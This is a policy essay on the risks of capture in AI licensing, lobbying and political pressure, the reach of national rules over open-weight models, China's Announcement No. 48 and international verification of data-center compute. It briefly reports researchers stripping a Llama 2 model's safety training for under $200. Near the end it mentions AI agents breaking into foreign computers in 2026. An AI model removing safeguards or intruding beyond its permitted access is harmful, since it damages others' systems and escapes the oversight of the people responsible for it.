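The economist George Stigler set out the best-known theory of regulatory capture in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, and that they mostly want it to protect them from new competitors. A cash subsidy attracts new firms, which then share the money, but a license requirement can keep them out.

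Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, hadn't allowed any new major airlines since its creation in 1938. Railroads used regulation against truckers. In Texas and Louisiana, trucks could carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and so competed with trains.

Voters put up with such rules because each loses little. Stigler estimated that oil import quotas cost $5 billion a year or more, about $25 per American. Few people would organize a campaign over $25, but the oil companies had billions at stake.

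The R Street Institute argues that AI companies could use regulation to raise their rivals' costs. On this theory, an AI license would be most valuable to the developers that already had one. Sincere safety campaigners may help these companies by persuading lawmakers that controls are necessary, leaving industry lobbyists to shape the details.

### What would prove capture?

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, warn that people allege capture much more often than they prove it. Every rule benefits someone, so finding a company that gained from a rule proves little. To show capture, they say, a critic needs to:

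- explain what the public interest requires, in a way that evidence could contradict
- show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest
- show that the industry meant to cause this change and did enough to explain a good part of it

Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest to meeting this standard, but they doubt that the industry's role has been proven even there. The evidence looks weaker in other famous cases. Historians often described a 1927 decision not to open more radio frequencies as a favor to existing broadcasters, but Moss and Carpenter report in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that listeners and radio manufacturers also wanted it, and that researchers found no evidence of improper pressure from broadcasters.

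Even real capture doesn't always justify abolishing a rule. The value of a captured rule is

net benefit = B − K − C

where B is the benefit the rule would have without capture, K is the cost of complying with it, and C is the damage from capture. If a licensing law would prevent $10 billion of harm and cost $3 billion to follow, it is still worth having when capture wastes $2 billion. If capture wastes $8 billion, the country would be better off without the law. Moss and Carpenter suspect that cases of the second kind are rare. They also think companies now try to weaken regulation more often than they try to use it against competitors.

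### Lobbying over the law

Most of the experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, likewise feared that AI companies would get weak rules or none. The researchers held 17 interviews in early 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Only three interviewees discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and one of them said the idea of regulatory barriers didn't apply when a training run costs a billion dollars.

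| Method of influence | Interviews that named it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Arguing that regulation would help China win an AI race |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Influence on academics | 10 | Funding researchers who also need the company's computers |
| Managing information | 9 | Withholding details of a model's training |
| Social and technical status | 7 | Dismissing experts who don't work in the industry |
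| Influence on the media | 7 | Sponsoring articles and events |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Supporting candidates who oppose regulation |

Most interviewees did not think American AI policy was already captured. The sample was small and not random, and the interviews took place before most of the laws and bills now in dispute existed.

Donations would probably rank higher now. AI-funded political groups spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Its main donors include the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A rival network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic barred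 its own donations from being spent on elections, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

More than a quarter of the money went into one Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In November, Leading the Future's side lost the competitive race where the network spent the most, and most of the Republicans whom either network backed also lost.

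These results suggest that AI money doesn't have much influence on who wins. It could still discourage legislators from writing AI laws if they expect an $8 million campaign against them. That effect would be hard to detect, because nobody counts the bills that legislators decide not to introduce.

The RAISE Act shows how hard it is to meet Carpenter and Moss's standard. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation. After technology companies lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul, the final law cut those maximums to $1 million and $3 million. Higher fines deter more violations, so the cut arguably moved policy away from the public interest, and the industry plainly wanted lower fines. But Hochul also wanted New York's law to resemble California's, and the White House was threatening states that regulated AI. Nobody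 has shown how much of the change came from lobbying.

### Did the companies that asked for licensing support it?

OpenAI's record doesn't fit Stigler's theory well. Sam Altman asked Congress for a licensing agency in 2023. If his aim was to keep out competitors, we would expect OpenAI to have supported strict bills afterward. Instead, it opposed California's broad safety bill in 2024, preferring federal rules. In May 2025, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous", and OpenAI opposed SB 53 that year. It moved toward binding rules only in 2026, when it supported parts of the FRONTIER Act and asked California to strengthen SB 53.

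Altman may have changed his mind, or OpenAI may have liked licensing more as a distant idea than as a bill. Either way, its conduct looks more like an effort to limit regulation than to keep out competitors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central AI regulator, accepts that technology companies have rarely lobbied for protection from competition in recent decades. It raises the concern that teachers, doctors, lawyers and other professionals threatened by AI would lobby the agency too.

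Anthropic has been more supportive of binding rules but has also tried to narrow them. In 2024 it asked California to drop a planned oversight office from a bill and to limit the state's power to punish companies before any harm occurred. After the bill was amended, Anthropic said it would probably do more good than harm. It endorsed SB 53 a year later, and in 2026 it called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models.

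### Information and jobs

After a law passes, the agency has to learn about the models, and the developers know the most about them. Companies can take advantage of this without lying, by sharing flattering examples and answering difficult questions slowly. Officials may also come to see problems as the industry does because they mostly talk to people who work in it.

American agencies usually have to invite public comments on proposed rules, which could let companies overwhelm officials with technical material. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested this with 2,664 comments on 40 federal requests concerning AI. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses cited less evidence than others, while those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources. The researchers found little support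 for the idea that public comments alone lead to capture. But they studied what people sent to agencies, not what agencies did with it, and companies that can meet officials privately may not need to submit long comments.

Jobs for former officials may matter more. Both leading American developers are recruiting from the Trump administration. Anthropic appointed at least two former Trump officials in 2026, one of them to its board, according to Cailian Press' *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026). Former Biden officials have also joined the AI industry, and the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group, keeps a list of them (Beaty, 2026, *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials*). In Europe, Wei and colleagues' interviewees mentioned Cédric O, a former French official known for criticizing technology companies. He later co-founded the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision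 in the AI Act that would have exempted the company from some duties.

An official who hopes to work for a company they regulate has a reason to go easy on it, but a job offer doesn't show that the official did. Some may even be stricter, to show companies their skill. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* looked at 27 people who had led AI work at federal agencies and found that the federal role mostly reinforced their existing careers. This is mildly reassuring, but most of them oversaw their own agencies' use of AI and had no power over developers.

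### Fees and compliance costs

An agency funded by fees may come to treat the companies that pay them as customers. Fees from drug companies cover most of the cost of the FDA's reviews of new medicines. The risk seems greater for the verifiers that developers would choose under the FRONTIER Act, and smaller for an evaluator funded by a fixed levy.

Compliance costs can also favor large companies when nobody intends it. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) summarizes economist Sam Peltzman's point that large drug companies can handle the cost of FDA trials far better than small ones, and that many small banks closed after the 2010 financial reforms. A $10 million AI license would take 0.1 percent of the revenue of a company with $10 billion in sales, but 20 percent of the revenue of a startup with $50 million.

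This burden matters less at the frontier, where a company that can't afford the license probably can't afford the training run either. But the small number of firms there makes it easier for the industry to organize a lobby, even if it may also make approval regulation practical, as Carpenter and Ezell suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about a few companies controlling the best models, which would add to this problem.

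### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft, but it has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. At Boeing, about 45 FAA staff supervised some 1,500 employees who did this work. For the 737 MAX, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could automatically push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor. During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful, letting it move part of the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. Key FAA engineers didn't learn of the change. Boeing also persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight the following March. Both planes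 crashed, killing 346 people.

In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of responding employees who did checks for the FAA reported feeling undue pressure. Boeing and other manufacturers had also lobbied Congress for more delegation. This is good evidence of intent and action, but it doesn't prove that capture caused the crashes. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, which could happen to an honest agency too. The FAA's conduct after the first crash is harder to excuse. It estimated that without a fix, there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, yet it only warned pilots and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

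An AI agency would be similarly tempted to delegate, because developers have far more experts than it does. The agency could let Alder's staff run the tests on Heron, but its own staff should choose some to repeat. Alder should also have to report any change that makes Heron more powerful, even if the change looks small.

### Nuclear power and excessive caution

Before 1975, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated American nuclear power. Few people trusted it to do both, so Congress split it up and gave safety regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Critics now say the NRC regulates too strictly. It approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012. NuScale, a company that designs small reactors, says it spent more than $500 million and 2 million hours of work preparing one design for approval. It applied at the end of 2016, and the NRC issued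 the final certification in January 2023.

Dependence on industry fees doesn't always make an agency lenient. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gets most of its money from the nuclear industry, but it charges applicants by the hour, which may even reward slow reviews.

The NRC was only partly responsible for the long gap. Electricity demand grew more slowly than utilities had expected, interest rates rose, construction costs soared, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island turned many people against nuclear power. But NRC officials had little reason to hurry, because they would be blamed for a meltdown but not for deaths from the coal plants that ran instead. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide, which gives a sense of how many lives are at stake when reactors aren't built.

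AI officials would have similar incentives. If Heron would bring $10 billion in benefits over the two years before a better model replaces it, each month of delay would cost about $400 million, spread among people who will never know what they missed. A deadline for decisions would help, but it can lead to careless approvals. Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before an FDA deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though the FDA disputed their data. The agency would therefore need enough staff to meet its deadline.

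### Political capture

Politicians can also use an agency for their own purposes. Having to please the regulator encourages drug companies to run honest trials, but it could encourage an AI company to keep its chatbot from criticizing the president.

The Cato Institute thinks an AI licensing agency would probably punish companies that an administration disliked, and that the danger is especially great because AI produces speech. There is a precedent in American broadcasting. In 1972, while the *Washington Post* was investigating Watergate, President Nixon privately predicted that it would have trouble renewing its television licenses. Nixon's associates soon challenged the licenses of two of its stations in Florida. The company kept the licenses but spent more than $1 million on lawyers.

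The federal government already tries to influence the output of AI models. A July 2025 executive order told agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and told officials to define those terms. A company that objects can give up its federal contracts, but under a licensing law it might have to leave the American market entirely. China's regulator already has that kind of power, and tests chatbots' answers before they launch.

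The independence of CAISI, the American government's testing center, is also in doubt. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). By November the center still had no permanent leader, its staff were reporting to the White House, and it had stopped publishing research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

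Carpenter and Moss's standard should apply to claims about politicians too. The public evidence doesn't settle whether the June 2026 controls on Anthropic were retaliation, a sincere response to a security risk, or some of both.

### Which remedies would help?

Publishing the agency's standards and the reasons for its decisions would help protect it from pressure by both companies and politicians. If the agency had to explain why it refused Heron and approved a similar model, favoritism would be easier to spot.

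Appeals are more one-sided. Alder would certainly challenge a refusal, but the people a bad approval puts at risk may not know about it or may have no right to sue. An agency that fears lawsuits would therefore lean toward approval. Moss and Carpenter mention a proposal to have the White House office that reviews regulations also review agencies' failures to act. That could correct the imbalance, unless the pressure comes from the White House. An inspector general who reports to Congress would be a better choice.

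Using several evaluators makes it harder for a company to win over all of them. If each of two evaluators has a 20 percent chance of overlooking a serious problem to please the company, and they decide independently, both will do so only 4 percent of the time. But they won't be independent if both hope for jobs at the same company. Splitting the work also leaves each evaluator with fewer of the scarce experts, which can make it more dependent on the industry. A good compromise would be one well-staffed agency with a second team that repeats a random sample of its evaluations.

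Limits on job changes have a similar drawback. Von Knebel notes in a policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila that temporary staff exchanges can build regulators' skills but raise concerns about the revolving door. A long ban on working in the industry after leaving would deter the engineers an agency most needs, who already take a large pay cut to join. A narrower rule could stop former officials from lobbying their old agency, and from joining a company within a year of deciding on its license. Higher salaries would also make officials less eager to leave.

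Exemptions for small companies directly address Stigler's concern, and SB 53's revenue threshold already works this way. But a small developer can build a dangerous model, particularly as training gets cheaper. Excusing small companies from most of the paperwork and having the government pay for their safety tests would be safer than excusing them from testing.

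## Can national rules reach foreign and freely downloadable models?

Even an agency that resists pressure from companies and politicians can enforce rules only against those within its reach. The Commerce Department was able to make Anthropic withdraw its models in June 2026, but it couldn't have forced the withdrawal of a Chinese open-weight model.

National rules have two gaps. Developers can work in another country, and once a developer anywhere publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies.

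Suppose Alder moves to a country with no AI law and trains Heron there. If it sells Heron in Europe, the EU can still fine the company or have the model taken off the market. If it publishes the weights instead, European businesses can download Heron without buying anything from Alder. Officials could order websites such as Hugging Face to remove the file and could forbid businesses to use it, which would keep Heron out of most commercial products. But a criminal who already had a copy could keep using it.

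A criminal who downloads a model could also change it. In 2023, researchers undid the safety training of a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Safeguards that an agency requires before release may therefore last only until someone retrains the published model.

Running a very large model takes expensive hardware, but far less of it than training one does. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills the memory of 25 H100s. At $4 an hour per chip, renting them costs $100 an hour. A cloud company watching for training runs that use 30,000 chips would have no reason to notice a customer renting 25.

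### How far behind open models are

If open models lag behind closed ones, a rule on closed models can still delay access to new capabilities until open models catch up. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on December 3 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. On October 16, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

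The two estimates measure different things. Raschka used scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which cover many kinds of work, so an open model can nearly catch up overall and still be weak at hacking. The estimates are also seven weeks apart, and a single strong release can shorten the gap by months. So the difference between them doesn't show that open models halved the gap in that time.

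If an agency holds back a closed model for D months and open models are L months behind, the public has to wait for the capability for roughly

delay ≈ the smaller of D and L

A 30-day review delays access by a month. Refusing a license for a year delays access by only about three months for general abilities, or six to seven for hacking. The delay can also be zero. When the government took Fable off the market, Anthropic found that the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could already find the same software flaws.

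The lag might grow if the agency kept a model off the market. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both accused Chinese laboratories of distilling their models, and outsiders can't distill a model they can't use. If the accusations are right, the lag is short partly because American companies sell access to their best models.

Even a few months' delay before open models catch up with closed ones can help people who defend software. Suppose defenders spend a month using a closed model to find the flaws in a widely used program, and each month after that, half of the users who are still exposed install the fixes. If attackers get an equally good open model three months after the defenders start, a quarter of users are still exposed, compared with about 2 percent if it takes six and a half months.

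Defenders can do much less with six months if the danger is a new pathogen, because they probably couldn't develop, test and distribute a vaccine in that time.

### Koonin and Mueller against control

In *Regulating AI Development*, a paper for Stanford University's Hoover Institution, the physicist Steven Koonin (2026) argues that no country can constrain frontier AI by itself, and that an international agreement probably wouldn't constrain it either. The paper is about efforts to stop or slow the development of more capable models. Koonin accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI inside their borders, for example in hiring or medicine.

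Koonin first argues that nobody could verify compliance. Making a nuclear weapon requires uranium or plutonium and large factories that inspectors can visit and satellites can see. Even biological weapons leave some traces, such as orders for dangerous DNA sequences. But a data center that trains AI looks much like one that forecasts the weather, and the finished model is a file.

Countries would also have strong reasons to cheat. Koonin points out that they have repeatedly missed their greenhouse gas targets, and AI offers military as well as economic advantages. Democracies would comply more openly than authoritarian states, so an agreement could hold back the more responsible side. Restraint would also be unpopular because it would mean giving up better cancer diagnosis, new medicines and higher crop yields, whereas few people lost anything comparable when their country chose not to build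 nuclear weapons.

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, reaches a similar conclusion in *It's Just Distributed Computing* (2025). He argues that what people call AI is the latest product of decades of progress in chips, networks, data and software, which also support almost everything else computers do. A government that tried to control AI through its computing power would therefore end up having to control computing as a whole.

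Mueller's argument depends on how much computing a dangerous model needs. A good gaming computer might perform 5×10¹³ operations a second in training, so it would need about 63,000 years to train Heron, and there is no need to regulate gaming computers to prevent that. But if the compute needed for a given capability kept halving every eight months, it would fall about 33,000-fold in ten years, and the same computer could then train a model as capable as Heron in about two years. It might not have enough memory, and no trend is certain to last that long. Still, Mueller is probably right about any one capability in the long run, but the most advanced models of the day will still need clusters that few organizations can afford.

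The same distinction applies to Koonin's claim that a "credit card and a cloud account will suffice". The paper's example, a model with 70 billion parameters, takes about 6×10²⁴ operations to train on 15 trillion tokens, a sixteenth of what Heron needs. A credit card can't pay for a frontier model, and Rahman and Tajdari showed that a cloud company can usually tell training from weather simulation by the readings from its chips. Koonin's point about foreign governments is stronger, because they can't see those readings.

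### Customers, chips and a few developers

Foreign developers usually want customers in large markets. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in Europe, wherever it trained the model, and Hadfield's proposed American registry would penalize businesses that bought access to an unregistered model. Such rules give governments considerable power over a foreign company that sells a service, but much less over one that earns nothing from their country.

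Excluding foreign customers can also backfire. According to Fortune, after the United States cut off access to Anthropic's models in June, Sung Kim, founder of the South Korean AI company Upstage, told reporters that South Korea had to become as self-reliant as it could. If a foreign customer switches to a downloaded Chinese model, American regulators have nobody to pressure.

Chips give the United States influence over developers that don't need American customers. Despite smuggling, export controls have probably helped keep China's share of the world's AI compute small. The controls have helped OpenAI and Anthropic stay in the lead, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), though Chinese companies are finding ways around them. But Washington may not keep the controls in place. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2, 2026) says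 Washington could enforce them firmly or trade them away in deals with China, but considers something in between more likely.

The Biden administration tried to use chips to extend American law to foreign models. Under its January 2025 rule, a Chinese company that had trained a model on chips subject to US controls would have needed an American license even to give that model to another company in China, as the law firm Simpson Thacher (2025) explains. BIS would have had little chance of noticing such a transfer. The rule exempted open-weight models, so the company could have avoided the license requirement by publishing the weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025.

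The small number of leading developers may matter most. Only a few companies, nearly all American or Chinese, make models near the top of the rankings, although Koonin describes frontier AI as the work of dozens of nations and hundreds of institutions. Each company has offices and staff that its government can reach before it publishes anything. If China stopped its companies from releasing open weights, the best new open model would be Amazon's, and by Raschka's figures the lag would roughly double, from three months to six. If the United States stopped American releases as well, the lag would grow further.

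A developer's home government can control an open-weight model before it is published, if it wants to. According to Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), China's government has not decided how far to go. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for the world to encourage open-source AI and for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster thinks the Chinese government sees the tension between these goals and insists on both. That month, according to AsiaOne, Reuters reported that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

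### What happened when Manus moved

Moving abroad doesn't always free a company from its home government. Manus, a Chinese startup, became famous in early 2025 for an AI agent that could carry out tasks on its own. That summer it moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore, and in December the American company Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion to $2.5 billion.

Chinese ministries began investigating within two weeks, as 荣智慧 (2026) recounts in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*. In April 2026 the government banned the purchase of Manus and told the parties to undo it. Manus announced in August that it had ended the deal and was independent again.

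The Chinese government could stop Meta from buying Manus even though Manus had its headquarters in Singapore and Meta is American. Founders and engineers who move abroad often leave family, property and business partners in China, and a buyer like Meta may not want a fight with Beijing. A company would be much harder to reach if it moved before it had built anything valuable and its founders never planned to return. Beijing acted after Manus had moved its people, and the case helped persuade officials to write more general rules.

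### China's Announcement No. 48

The commerce and science ministries published those rules in draft on October 16, 2026, as Announcement No. 48. The commerce ministry's text, 商务部 (2026), proposes adding 40 technologies to a list of those that companies may not export or may export only with a license. Twenty-three of them concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The public could comment on the draft until November 15.

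A large model would need an export license if it met any one of three conditions, according to 荣智慧:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- its abilities rank among the world's top ten

The ranking condition fills a gap in American and European thresholds because it covers highly capable models even if their developers used little compute. But like Hooker's relative threshold, it leaves developers unsure before training whether their models will be covered. Rankings also differ from one another.

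China would also restrict some smaller models because of their training data. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026), it would ban exports of models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data", the category most sensitive for national security, and require a license for those trained on "important data". The draft would also ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and alter malicious code. Technology that helps people find software flaws, which defenders also need, would require a license.

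The draft would not restrict most ordinary business. A ministry spokesperson told Xinhua that a Chinese company would not need a license to let foreigners use a restricted model through a website, an app or a programming interface. It would need one to install the model on a foreign customer's own computers. This is nearly the opposite of the American order in June, which treated a foreigner's use of Anthropic's models as an export even though the weights never left the company's servers.

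The draft also doesn't stop companies from publishing weights. It exempts models that are already public, and developers could get automatic licenses for future open releases, according to 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters, but 荣智慧 expects their open versions to face no real restriction. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is about as large but closed, so it doesn't qualify for the exemption.

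The controls therefore seem better suited to preventing another Manus than to keeping dangerous models away from foreigners. An attacker abroad could still download a powerful open model. But officials could make the automatic license harder to get without designing a new system, so China could quickly shut off the main source of strong open models if it changed its policy.

One part of the announcement took effect immediately. Until the revised list comes into force, an exporter of any technology in the draft must first register on a ministry website. This applies to transferring ownership abroad, licensing the technology for use abroad, passing control of it to a foreign owner, and any other case in which the ministry asks for registration. It also applies to exports that had begun but weren't complete on October 16. The exporter must name the recipient and the country, describe the technology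 and its purpose, and estimate the price. The ministry's spokesperson said this would help officials learn about demand for such exports and guard against risks.

According to *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (Yuyuan Tantian, 2026), DeepSeek and MiniMax registered models and then released them openly or licensed them abroad, and officials handled both registrations within a week. ChinaTechNews reports that Yuyuan Tantian is a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster and that neither company had immediately commented.

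The ministry will easily notice an unregistered company that publishes its weights or sells itself to a foreign buyer. A company that quietly sends a model to one customer abroad would be much harder to catch. Even so, the announcement weakens Koonin's argument about self-interest, because China is preparing to restrict some of its AI exports without a treaty, and it is doing so because it thinks the controls serve its own security.

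### What an agreement would have to verify

Two governments that agreed to limit AI training would each need to check that the other was complying. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, examines which agreements could be checked this way. It deliberately assumes difficult conditions: developers can spread training over many small data centers, algorithms improve quickly, and intelligence agencies and armies use AI for secret work that an agreement might still have to cover.

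| Agreement | Verifiable now? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Sharing AI chips | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Pooling resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulating what data centers compute | No | Yes |
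| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Harack and colleagues agree with Koonin that one country can't reliably learn from outside what another is computing. Satellites and spies can reveal a large data center or an unusual demand for electricity, but not what the chips are doing. They disagree with Koonin about what governments could do if they cooperated. Harack and colleagues think cooperating governments could verify compliance with rules on data centers within a few years, because AI needs specialized chips, which inspectors can count.

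The governments would begin by declaring what chips they have and where. Inspectors could visit the sites, count the chips and compare the totals with manufacturers' sales records. The count would have to be very accurate. The world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so missing 1 percent would leave 220,000 unaccounted for, enough for seven clusters like Heron's.

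Next, inspectors would need records of what the declared chips had done. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme in which data centers install simple devices built only for verification, and the governments share a separate data center whose hardware and software they have all examined. The devices could record digital fingerprints of the chips' work. The shared center could then rerun a sample of that work to check it, much as inspectors would in Shavit's proposal. The center would report only whether the work complied, so neither side would see the other's models or data.

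The sample could be small. Suppose a country has 2 million H100-equivalents, roughly what China had at the end of 2025. Training Heron in secret would use 30,000 of them for 100 days, or about 0.4 percent of the country's computing for the year. If the center reran n pieces of work chosen at random, the chance of hitting at least one piece of Heron's training would be

1 − (1 − 0.004)ⁿ

This reaches 95 percent at about 750 pieces. The calculation assumes that the country declared all its chips and that nobody tampered with the records, so the agreement would also need the chip count and the inspections.

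Secrecy is the hardest political problem. A government that reveals enough to prove its compliance may also reveal military secrets, and it will worry that the other side has hidden something in the verification equipment. Harack and colleagues therefore want all parties to be able to examine the shared center. Rules for AI in weapons would still be much harder to verify, because weapons move around and armies won't let a rival inspect them closely.

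Algorithms could also improve so much in five years that an agreement limited to the largest data centers would miss many capable models. Harack and colleagues designed their scheme to cover small data centers for this reason, but each additional site raises the cost and requires inspection. A scheme of this kind could keep developers from training new dangerous models, but it would not recall weights they had already published.

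Verification doesn't resolve Koonin's doubts about self-interest, because it can't make a government want an agreement. It can, however, reassure a government that wants one but fears its rival would cheat. Harack and colleagues note that new methods of checking missiles helped the United States and the Soviet Union conclude a treaty on intermediate-range nuclear weapons in 1987. Koonin mentions that the historian Niall Ferguson, writing separately for the Hoover Institution, favors moving quickly toward AI arms control between the United States and China.

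### The Paris Call and the UN appeal

By early December 2026, diplomacy had produced no agreement requiring this machinery. On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The text has no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China, which have power over nearly all the leading developers, didn't sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

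AsiaOne reports that those two governments have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, and that in September they set up a dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents involving advanced AI. The channel could help if an AI agent from one country broke into computers in the other, as American agents did elsewhere in 2026. But that depends on the developer discovering the break-in and telling its government, which took OpenAI weeks in the Australian case.

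On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). If they meet that deadline, they will have a framework before anyone can reliably verify limits on what data centers compute. They could still agree to share knowledge of risks, report incidents and pool money for research. They could also start building and testing the equipment needed to verify those limits, which would make a stricter agreement possible later.
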